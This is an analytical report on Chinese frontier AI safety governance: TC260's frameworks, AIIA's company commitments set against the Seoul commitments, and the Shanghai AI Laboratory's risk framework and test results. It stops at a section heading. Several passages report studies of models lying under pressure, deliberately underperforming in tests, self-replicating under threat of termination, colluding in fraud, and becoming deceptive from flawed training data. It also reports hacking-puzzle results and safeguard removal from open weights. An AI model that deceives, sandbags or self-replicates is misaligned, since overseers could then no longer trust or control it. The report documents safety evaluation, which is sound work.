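Sheehan and Singer compare the frameworks to the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which mapped the existing and future standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these had taken effect by October, but they covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which helps with false information and fraud but has little to do with catastrophic risks.

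TC260 moved even faster on grading, inviting organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks ten days after it released version 2.0. Such a standard could settle whether one very high score, like the biology agent's, is enough to put a system in the top level. It could also specify what evidence a regulator needs for the intelligence score, which would be a natural place to require a dangerous capability evaluation.

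In March 2026, TC260 set up Working Group 9 on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. None of the group's six priorities for 2026 was dangerous capability evaluation, though it had seemed well placed to bring in frontier risk testing. The CAC guides the committee, so the chairman's expertise doesn't determine its agenda.

Chinese policy has gone further on agents than on any other frontier risk. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over agents' decisions. Outlook India reports that China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would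 be the first of its kind in the world.

Unlike the recommended standard behind filing, a mandatory one would have legal force of its own, and it could apply to an agent whether or not its service had to file. It would add more to frontier risk testing if it required companies to test whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment than if it only required keeping logs and asking for human approval, which would regulate how companies deploy agents.

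The agent policy also shows that rules on a risk can come before the framework covers it, and that the framework can collect rules already under way. The ministries acted in May, four months before TC260 gave agents their own section in version 3.0. By then, according to OhmyNews, China had a technical document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026.

There was still no sign of a standard for dangerous capability evaluation at the end of October 2026. Hu Naying of CAICT, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the year before, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that China had a foundation of safety assessments and standards. But she thought its methods needed more work on testing during development, high-risk autonomous abilities, and monitoring after deployment.

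Hu wants evaluators to test what a model can do as well as whether it stays within its limits. For highly autonomous models, she recommends stronger independent testing before release and a new assessment whenever a developer makes a major update, adds tools or widens the model's permissions. These independent tests would go much further than the in-house reassessments that filing already requires.

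Some of the delay is understandable, because a standard needs a method that gives similar results in different laboratories, and evaluators everywhere are still working out how to test a model that may notice it is being tested. But this doesn't explain why TC260 hasn't started with easier tasks. Evaluators abroad have been publishing cyber tests for years, and TC260 could have recommended one before the method was perfect, as it did with the question banks for chatbots.

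### Who the frameworks are for

The passages on catastrophic risks are more likely to become requirements if TC260 writes its frameworks mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. If the frameworks are mainly diplomacy, these passages may be there to impress foreigners and are unlikely to lead to much testing.

TC260 itself gives grounds for the diplomatic reading. It opened version 1.0 by saying that the framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative had called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", and the official English text of version 1.0 uses the same phrase. All three versions have official English translations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an official from the national cyber emergency response team, which had organised the drafting, said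 at the launch of version 2.0 that the new version would help cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

The government has also used the latest version abroad. The day after version 3.0 was released, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. He cited the framework as part of China's response, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The principles for trustworthy AI in an appendix include two that would not help a company test a model: respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides (OhmyNews).

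Sheehan and Singer still judge version 2.0 to be mainly domestic. The CAC released it at its own annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a project on spreading the use of AI instead. The acknowledgments include Alibaba, Huawei and the state's main technical bodies. Above all, version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards.

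Version 3.0 strengthens their case. In the new preface, TC260 doesn't mention the Initiative and presents the document as a response to changes in the technology. The official release notice, which Xinhua carried, links the Initiative only to the two earlier versions. The new text also repeats the language of China's leaders. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the last three of which appeared in the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo session.

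Vocabulary also seems to have passed from TC260 to the party leadership. TC260 had used "inherent" for flaws in the technology itself since 2024, and it added a category of derivative, or secondary, risks in 2025. Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" came only in July 2026, so his speechwriters may well have taken the distinction from TC260. That would be a domestic channel from technical experts to the top of the party, and important evidence for the state-channels account.

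Another explanation is bureaucratic. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding laws since its generative AI rules, and argues that the annual frameworks let it keep its influence through TC260. On this view, the most important readers are other Chinese ministries. Similarly, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

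The evidence suggests that the frameworks as a whole were written for a domestic audience, but individual passages may have been meant for different readers. One sign of a passage's audience is whether its content reaches a standard, since a warning written only for foreigners could stay in the framework indefinitely. Loss of control by agents will be covered by a mandatory standard that is on the way. Weapons knowledge has not reached a standard so far, although TC260 wrote about it in 2024 and expanded on it in 2025. The main countermeasure is still to filter the training data, and no TC260 standard requires a company to check whether the filtering worked.

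## Where the December 2024 commitments came from

TC260 has not required companies to run dangerous capability evaluations, so Chinese developers that promise to run them do so voluntarily. On 24 December 2024, seven months after the AI Seoul Summit, 17 companies signed the widest set of safety commitments by Chinese developers, which AIIA had organised. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), this was the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Accounts differ on whether AIIA adapted the Seoul commitments for domestic use or added to a series of industry pledges that it had begun in 2019.

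### What the companies promised

The English text is in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The companies made six promises:

1. Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take "appropriate" measures when releasing open-source models, and manage risks from development through to deployment.
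2. Have experts red-team models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses, before each release or update. For large models, concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law.
3. Watch for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, and protect business secrets and users' privacy.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare an emergency response.
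5. Disclose safety measures, describe what each model can do, where it applies and where it falls short, and inform the public of potential risks.
6. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

The second promise comes closest to frontier risk testing, but a company could keep it by checking whether its model gives sound medical or legal advice. None of the five Beijing red lines is among the six promises. The "uncontrollable elements" in the sixth promise hint at loss of control, but as a subject for research rather than something to test for before launch.

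Seven of the nine leading developers in the SemiAnalysis count signed: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance, through its cloud company Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun did not. The other ten signatories were 01.AI, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Few of these ten compete at the frontier of general-purpose models, which may be one reason so much of the text concerns ordinary data protection and network security.

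AIIA is less independent of the state than the phrase "industry alliance" suggests. A group of institutions led by CAICT launched it in October 2017, and New America's *Translation* (2019) says it appears to be a "pseudo-official organization". CAICT still provides its secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general. Wei Kai, who has senior posts at both bodies, is also secretary-general of MIIT's AI standards committee, according to Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media. The people who ask companies to sign AIIA's commitments also test models and help write the ministry's standards.

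### The two texts side by side

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories affirmed a list of current best practices and made eight numbered promises.

| Subject | December 2024 commitments | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | A named safety leader and a specialised team | Assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
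| Red-teaming | Before each release or update, to improve performance, safety and reliability | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
| Transparency | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations, potential risks and safety measures | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; how the company carries out its promises, with more detail for governments |
| Data security | Protection against poisoned training data and leaks of users' data | No separate promise |
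| Infrastructure security | Monitoring, penetration tests and an emergency plan | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights |
| Open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate promise |
| Thresholds | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and specific examples |
| Going over a threshold | No specific promise | Continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold; otherwise do not develop or deploy the model |
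| Safety framework | No duty to publish one | Publish one on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to protect their unreleased weights, which a thief or hostile state would most want, while the Chinese signatories focused on protecting customers' data and the systems that run the models. That focus makes sense for companies that publish their weights anyway, and it matches duties they already had under Chinese data law.

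The thresholds make the biggest practical difference. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a simulated hospital network without help in 6 of 20 attempts. Under the Seoul commitments, it should already have set out how much of this ability it considers intolerable. If six successes are too many, it has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. A developer that signed only the December commitments has done what it promised once it has red-teamed the model, followed its own procedure for dealing with risks and told the public about them. It can then release the model, and if it publishes the weights, it only has to take the safety measures it considers appropriate.

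"Baselines" are the nearest thing to thresholds in the December text, but the companies did not say what the baselines should measure or what would happen if a model crossed one. The Chinese wording is looser still. The English version has "realistic" baselines, while in a later Chinese version with the same first promise, which the security news site Secrss (2025) reproduces, the companies promise baselines that fit their "actual needs" (符合实际需求).

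### The argument that Seoul was the model

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes the best-known case for a foreign origin. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he argues that the similar promises and "sometimes identical language" give good reason to think that the Seoul commitments "directly inspired" the Chinese text. Elmgren, Singer and Guest later wrote in AI Frontiers that the December commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones.

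Singer also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, because a global agreement without Chinese developers would have limited use. He doesn't name the companies or say how they replied, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Zhipu, which later signed the AIIA commitments too, therefore knew about the Seoul proposals months before AIIA produced its own text. If Singer is right, some other Chinese companies probably did as well.

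Singer argues that AIIA wrote a new text, rather than encouraging its members to sign the existing one, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. He therefore sees a pattern in which China prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic project in "Party-speak". His precedent is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The December text does contain such language, as in the companies' promise to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development".

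The precedent is only a loose match, because the Initiative came before Bletchley, whereas the December commitments came after Seoul, when Chinese companies had already had a chance to sign the Seoul text. Singer nevertheless expected that the domestic commitments could lead more of them to sign in Paris, and that partly happened. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had both signed AIIA's commitments six weeks earlier, joined the Seoul commitments, according to MLex (2025). Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek did not join at that time. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had fulfilled the commitments, though they also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

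Singer suggests that the thresholds disappeared because red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy. The government was also trying to show that it would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Another possible reason is that the Seoul signatories were supposed to define their thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate, but China's government had not taken up the subject. The law firm Freshfields notes that 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds, and that China was not among them. An alliance guided by a ministry had no official position to follow and little reason to invent one. No direct evidence from the people who drafted the text supports either explanation.

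### AIIA's earlier pledge

AIIA had asked companies to discipline themselves long before Seoul. On 31 May 2019, it published a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline and invited comments for a month. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows that the draft already contained much of the later text. Signatories would evaluate their systems' safety and potential risks, make the systems more transparent, protect data, and keep studying the risks of AI. They would also ensure that people could supervise a system and promptly take it over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control".

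The 2024 commitments also resembled the 2019 pledge in form. Companies in 2019 were to practise the pledge and "accept society's supervision", and AIIA's signatories in 2024 again presented their promises as self-regulation under outside oversight. Such pledges are common in China, and other bodies use them for narrower problems. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released one on how AI agents handle personal data, with 31 companies among its first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

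However, the 2019 draft did not call for red-teaming, testing before each release or naming a safety leader. The continual testing of algorithms it did call for was meant to stop them from discriminating against users. Its article on openness encouraged companies to share their tools and data without asking for any safeguards. Foreign influence could explain these differences, but AIIA would have updated its text anyway after five years of progress in AI, including the arrival of ChatGPT.

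AIIA and CAICT were also discussing the dangers of more advanced AI before the Seoul summit. In January 2024, a policy and law working group at AIIA and a CAICT research office held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #10*. One of the working group's chairs was Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who later helped draft the national standard on which filing is based. CAICT had also done earlier work on AI safety, including a 2022 framework that it cites in its January 2026 governance report.

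The domestic account also explains why the commitments might matter more than most voluntary pledges. Singer writes that in 2019 and 2020, alongside the pledge, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If AIIA's voluntary texts tend to become law, companies have a reason to take part early, and the promise to red-team before release could become a legal requirement.

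Matt Sheehan's history of those two regulations, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), makes AIIA's part look smaller. It traces the first to the party's alarm at the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm chose what people read, and the second to popular face-swapping videos. A magazine article about delivery workers led regulators to add protections for people whose shifts an algorithm sets. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" rather than "deepfakes". Regulators did ask technical organisations close to the government, a description that would fit CAICT, to explore options, but many others also shaped the result. AIIA's pledges may be a good early sign of what regulators are considering without causing it.

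### How much the wording proves

The December commitments overlap with the Seoul text mostly in the list of best practices, which includes red-teaming, cybersecurity, reporting on a model's abilities and limits, and research on risks. The Seoul list closely follows, item by item, the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. Those companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations and to use AI on society's greatest challenges. Both ideas also appear in the December text. AIIA could have taken them from the White House list, the Seoul text, or the published practices of any large developer.

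The Seoul commitments were distinctive for their numbered promises on thresholds, on holding back a dangerous model and on publishing a safety framework. AIIA copied none of these, and even one would have made Seoul the obvious source. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that AIIA's drafters followed international practice, but weak evidence that they worked from the Seoul text in particular.

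The timing and the approach to Chinese companies are better evidence for Singer's view than the wording is. Seoul probably prompted AIIA to act, and perhaps suggested the idea of having a group of leading developers sign together. If the drafters did work from the Seoul text, the December 2024 commitments look less impressive, because the drafters would have seen the promise not to deploy a dangerous model and chosen to leave it out.

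The most direct sign of foreign influence appeared after the signing. CAICT asked the companies to describe by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out their promises, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI reports that CAICT encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both set thresholds for catastrophic risks. The signatories had not promised anything similar. Both frameworks were older than the Seoul summit, so CAICT's request suggests foreign influence but does not show that it came through Seoul.

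The commitments may also have both domestic and foreign origins. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, companies and journalists studied foreign debates throughout the making of the earlier rules, including New York City's requirements on algorithmic transparency, and adapted what they found useful. The December commitments fit that description well. A domestic body with its own history of pledges took the parts of international practice that suited its ministry and added data security, open source and a list of industries. The list is the most clearly local part, since MIIT's main concern with AI is getting factories and other businesses to use it.

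### The revision of July 2025

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another MIIT institute released a revised version of AIIA's commitments in CnAISDA's name, with a more international purpose. The first five promises stayed the same. A new seventh promise commits signatories to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks.

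The two language versions give different reasons for making such promises. In English, the signatories say that self-discipline is critical for "gaining the trust of the international community", but the Chinese text that Secrss reproduces has only "social trust" (社会信任). The English version of December 2024 already mentioned the trust of "the global community", so AIIA had foreign readers in mind from the start. CAICT reported that foreign participants at the conference praised the commitments highly. *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, a China Daily article (Xu, 2026), reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted them.

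The revised sixth promise added wording on assessing and preventing the abuse of AI, which brought the text closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse risks. But it dropped the references to agents and robots, along with the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which had been the text's only hint at loss of control. The revised text still had no thresholds and no duty to publish a safety framework.

CAICT said it would work with the companies to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and "testing and verification". CAICT and AIIA had already begun the disclosure by launching a website that briefly summarizes 43 common practices for carrying out the original six promises, drawn from replies CAICT had been collecting since March. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about any one company, so they are not much help in finding out which companies had tested for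 catastrophic risks.

The website also listed five new signatories, which brought the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so the commitments covered little more frontier AI development than before.

DeepSeek's position is disputed. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that it was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented on their article that there had been no second round to sign, only AIIA's plan for future work, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies that had disclosed how they carried out the original commitments. Concordia AI's description of the website, with five companies joining the original 17, fits the reader's account better. Even if DeepSeek was absent from the new version, that is therefore weak evidence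 that it had withdrawn from its earlier promises.

### The agent commitments of February 2026

AIIA addressed agents again in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety. Concordia AI mentions them as an example of AIIA's work on agents before the agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China that winter and led several government agencies to issue security warnings. Little else about the commitments is public in English, and the available information doesn't show whether the companies promised to test their agents before release.

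The timing suits AIIA's domestic agenda. More than 300 delegates attended the alliance's plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that Yu Xiaohui made stronger industry self-discipline one of AIIA's five priorities for the year, and that an MIIT official also called for more self-regulation. The Seoul commitments have no separate promise on agents, so AIIA could not simply have adapted them this time. It might still have looked to other foreign examples, such as the governance framework for agents that Singapore had published in January. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts that framework with China's more top-down approach.

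Three months later, the CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT issued their joint policy on agents. AIIA again appears to have foreshadowed regulation, and a connection is plausible because MIIT was involved in both the pledge and the policy. But three months is a short time for three agencies to turn a pledge into a joint policy, so they may well have started drafting it before the companies signed. If so, AIIA was preparing its members for rules that were already coming.

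The policy also leaves room for more pledges. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Because the tiers depend on the sector, a very capable agent could be subject only to self-regulation if its developer sells it for a harmless purpose.

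## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, its tests and its sources

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and calls for holding back a model that crosses one. The December 2024 commitments did neither. The laboratory also applied the framework to 18 models and published the results as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) on 22 July, four days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai.

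Unlike a pledge, the report names the benchmarks, software and research behind it, which helps to show where the testing came from.

### Six stages and three zones

The framework reached its second version in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, follow the same six stages:

1. Identify the ways in which a model could cause severe harm.
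2. Set thresholds for the harms that are unacceptable.
3. Analyse the model's risks before development and before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
4. Evaluate the results by placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigate the risks until they are acceptable.
6. Govern the process through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability.

The thresholds in the second stage are red and yellow lines. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one, so reaching a yellow line is an early warning.

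The laboratory describes each scenario with three elements, which it calls E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model's own hidden goals. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is a small risk if the hospital's security staff run it on an isolated copy of their network. If a ransomware gang runs the same model against the live network, E and T are much worse, although C hasn't changed.

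A developer can routinely deploy a model in the green zone, as long as it keeps monitoring the model. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The laboratory's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve as fast as capability. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, where equal progress in both follows a 45-degree line. The law describes a goal rather than an observed trend. In the laboratory's own tests, newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

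### One model's hacking ability, from start to finish

DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, is a good example because it did best on the laboratory's main hacking test. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

The laboratory first identified two ways a model could contribute to cyberattacks. The model could help a human attacker work faster or above their skill level ("uplift"), or it could carry out the whole attack itself ("autonomy").

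The laboratory then used E-T-C to describe possible attacks. The environments included anonymous criminal servers, a large network of hijacked computers and a secret state operation. The threat sources ranged from people who want cheap, large-scale attacks to well-resourced organisations such as state-sponsored groups. For the uplift test, the laboratory chose an attacker with some knowledge who uses the model to exploit known flaws.

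It tested the capability with CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 10 of the 40, or 25%.

In the evaluation stage, the laboratory concluded that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, which put DeepSeek-R1-0528 in the green zone. This stage is harder to follow because the laboratory's account of the puzzle test doesn't give a score that would have put a model in the yellow zone. The yellow lines are scenarios, so someone has to judge whether solving 10 puzzles, or 25%, brings a scenario within reach, and two careful testers could disagree.

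If the result had been yellow, mitigation would have meant measures such as checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Governance would have meant a review board making sure this happened. But the laboratory could do none of this, because DeepSeek had developed the model and already released the weights.

The same was true of every other model in the study. The laboratory chose from models that were available by 10 July 2025, so the results could not have delayed any release. The framework is written for developers deciding what to do with their own models, but these tests were an outside check on products already in use.

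### What the laboratory found

The 18 models, eight of them Chinese, came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory tested them in seven areas and updated five of those areas in February 2026.

| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out attacks autonomously | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex attack scenarios |
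| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Most models may be in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow | Newer models; training against manipulation |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of flawed training data |
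| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goals while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that pick up unsafe habits |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Scenario with limited resources and a threat of termination |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone | None |

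The laboratory gave collusion no zone because the danger depends on how multiple agents interact in a social system, and can't be judged from a single model's ability. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. None of the seven areas covers accidents, such as an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure.

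The result for biology and chemistry deserves the most attention because this was the only area where the laboratory could neither clear the models nor say that they were dangerous. It couldn't rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more. Yet it left this area out of the February 2026 update. Concordia AI's monitoring platform does cover biological and chemical risks, so somebody in China was still measuring them.

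The cyber tests also show that a quiz reveals little about a dangerous ability. The smallest Llama model answered 83% of the questions correctly on CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, but solved none of the 40 puzzles. With its reasoning mode switched on, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b did slightly worse on CyberMetric (86.0% instead of 87.1%) but solved two puzzles instead of none. The larger Qwen-3-32b went from two puzzles to seven. A tester who relied on a question bank, as China's filing system does, would have missed these differences.

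### How hard the testers pushed

In the puzzle test, the laboratory gave each model one attempt at each puzzle, with up to three answers and 30 messages. It set looser limits for GAIA, a collection of everyday tasks for AI assistants that it used to test general ability. There it allowed 75 messages and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of five attempts.

The laboratory's single-attempt testing probably understates what these models could do in practice, because an attacker can try again. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five.

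The message limit has a similar effect. Many attempts, including some by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's strongest models, failed because the model ran out of messages. The laboratory attributes this to gaps in reasoning or knowledge. That may be right for the weak models, but checking it for the strong ones would have required letting them continue.

Some evidence supports the laboratory's position. Across all the models, 83 of the 90 successful solutions came with the first answer submitted. Models that started with a wrong answer rarely went on to find the right one, so extra answers would probably not have helped much. Most of the solved puzzles were also easy for people. The fastest human teams had solved the large majority of them in less than 11 minutes, though two had taken 42 and 132 minutes.

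Small differences between the models mean very little. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 22.5%, so DeepSeek led them by one puzzle, attempted once.

The laboratory calculated each model's "safety score" in this test by subtracting its success rate from one. A model therefore gets the same score whether it refuses to hack or isn't able to. That is acceptable in a frontier risk test of open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. But it makes the AI-45° Law nearly impossible to satisfy here, because a model that gets better at solving these puzzles gets a lower safety score, even if its developer has improved the safeguards.

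The laboratory also reported that models scoring below 0.4 on its overall capability scale posed almost no risk in the puzzle test, while the risk rose clearly for those above 0.8. This looks like the missing numerical threshold, but it couldn't serve as one, because the scale is relative. For each benchmark, the laboratory calculated

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

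and then averaged the results. On GAIA the lowest score was 4.9 and the highest 61.2. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 52.7, which comes to 0.85. If the laboratory added a new model that scored 90, Claude's result would fall to 0.56, although nothing about Claude had changed. A limit set at 0.8 would drift upwards with every better model.

### Version 1.5 and its countermeasures

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the laboratory's report, tested 13 models available by 31 January 2026. Eight came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Coverage of Chinese industry is much better than in 2025, when Alibaba and DeepSeek were the only Chinese companies included, though the update omits DeepSeek.

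The cyber tests became harder. Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark for autonomous attacks, for a total of 32 environments. On the hacking puzzles, the newer models still failed when they had to plan far ahead or reverse-engineer complex software, and they still rarely corrected their own mistakes.

In the new work on deception, a model became dishonest even in unrelated areas when 1 to 5% of its training examples were flawed. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on slightly contaminated data could therefore make it deceptive by accident.

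In 2025 the laboratory studied uncontrolled AI research by examining whether models hid their goals. Liu and colleagues later looked instead at agents that develop unsafe habits as they work, for instance by remembering a shortcut that had earned a reward or by reusing a malicious tool. They also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that spending time there made them less safe.

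The main addition was a set of countermeasures, which had mixed results. The most successful was training that reduced opinion shifts in the persuasion tests by up to 62.36% without harming the models' general abilities. To counter cyber offence, one AI system attacked a network while another repaired it, over repeated rounds, which fixed more flaws. Reducing the share of bad training data made models only marginally more honest, and reminding agents to be safe gave protection that Liu and colleagues call superficial.

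The two countermeasures that worked best seem to protect the target rather than restrain the attacking model. Repairing a network doesn't make the model that attacks it less capable. The persuasion training was meant to reduce "persuasion vulnerabilities" in tests where one model tries to persuade another, so it appears to make models harder to persuade rather than less persuasive. That could protect agents from one another, but it may not reduce models' influence on people, which was the reason the laboratory put most models in the yellow zone in 2025.

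It is also harder to tell from version 1.5 which zone each model is in. The 2025 report assigned a zone to each test in its summary table and said in its abstract that no model had crossed a red line. The new abstract, introduction and summary table don't assign zones. Liu and colleagues describe "critical safety risks" from persuasion and "dangerous failure modes" in the self-replication tests, but a developer following the framework would need to know whether its model had crossed a red line.

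### Adapting the framework to open weights

The original framework's measures for yellow-zone models assumed that the developer still controlled access, but developers lose that control once the weights are public. This problem mattered more in China than almost anywhere else.

Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's danger. Tse and colleagues tried to fix this in November 2026. They recommended that, before release, developers also retrain or edit the model to remove its safeguards, and test the most dangerous version that others could make.

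Open weights also lower the ability level at which a model should count as dangerous. A company that offers a model only through its own service can block some attackers, but open weights are available to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded organisations. A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

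The zones now correspond to ways of releasing the weights:

- A green model can have a full open release if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after users have modified it.
- A yellow model should have a staged or restricted release, for instance to vetted researchers first.
- A red model should stay unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. If a model turns out to be red after its release, only outside measures such as better defences remain.

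Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and finally published the weights.

They also add a fourth element to E-T-C, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. A model that can design phishing campaigns that defeat most email filters might be over the threshold this year and under it next year if email providers improve their filters. Accounting for resilience is sensible, but it makes the threshold even less precise. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" rather than a test for each element. They don't say who should judge a country's resilience, or which country's resilience counts when anyone in the world can download the model.

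Another recommendation gives Chinese developers a way to avoid intensive testing. Tse and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance. They reason that a model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But closed models have access controls that open ones lack, so some people who could misuse an open model may not be able to get the same help from a closed one. The comparison also changes as closed models do. If American closed models became much more dangerous, a Chinese developer could release a more dangerous open model than before with only light testing. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over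 successive releases, and they recommend periodic reviews of whether the threshold for release has shifted.

The companion leaves out loss of control for lack of substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, but promises to add it if such evidence appears.

### What the laboratory borrowed

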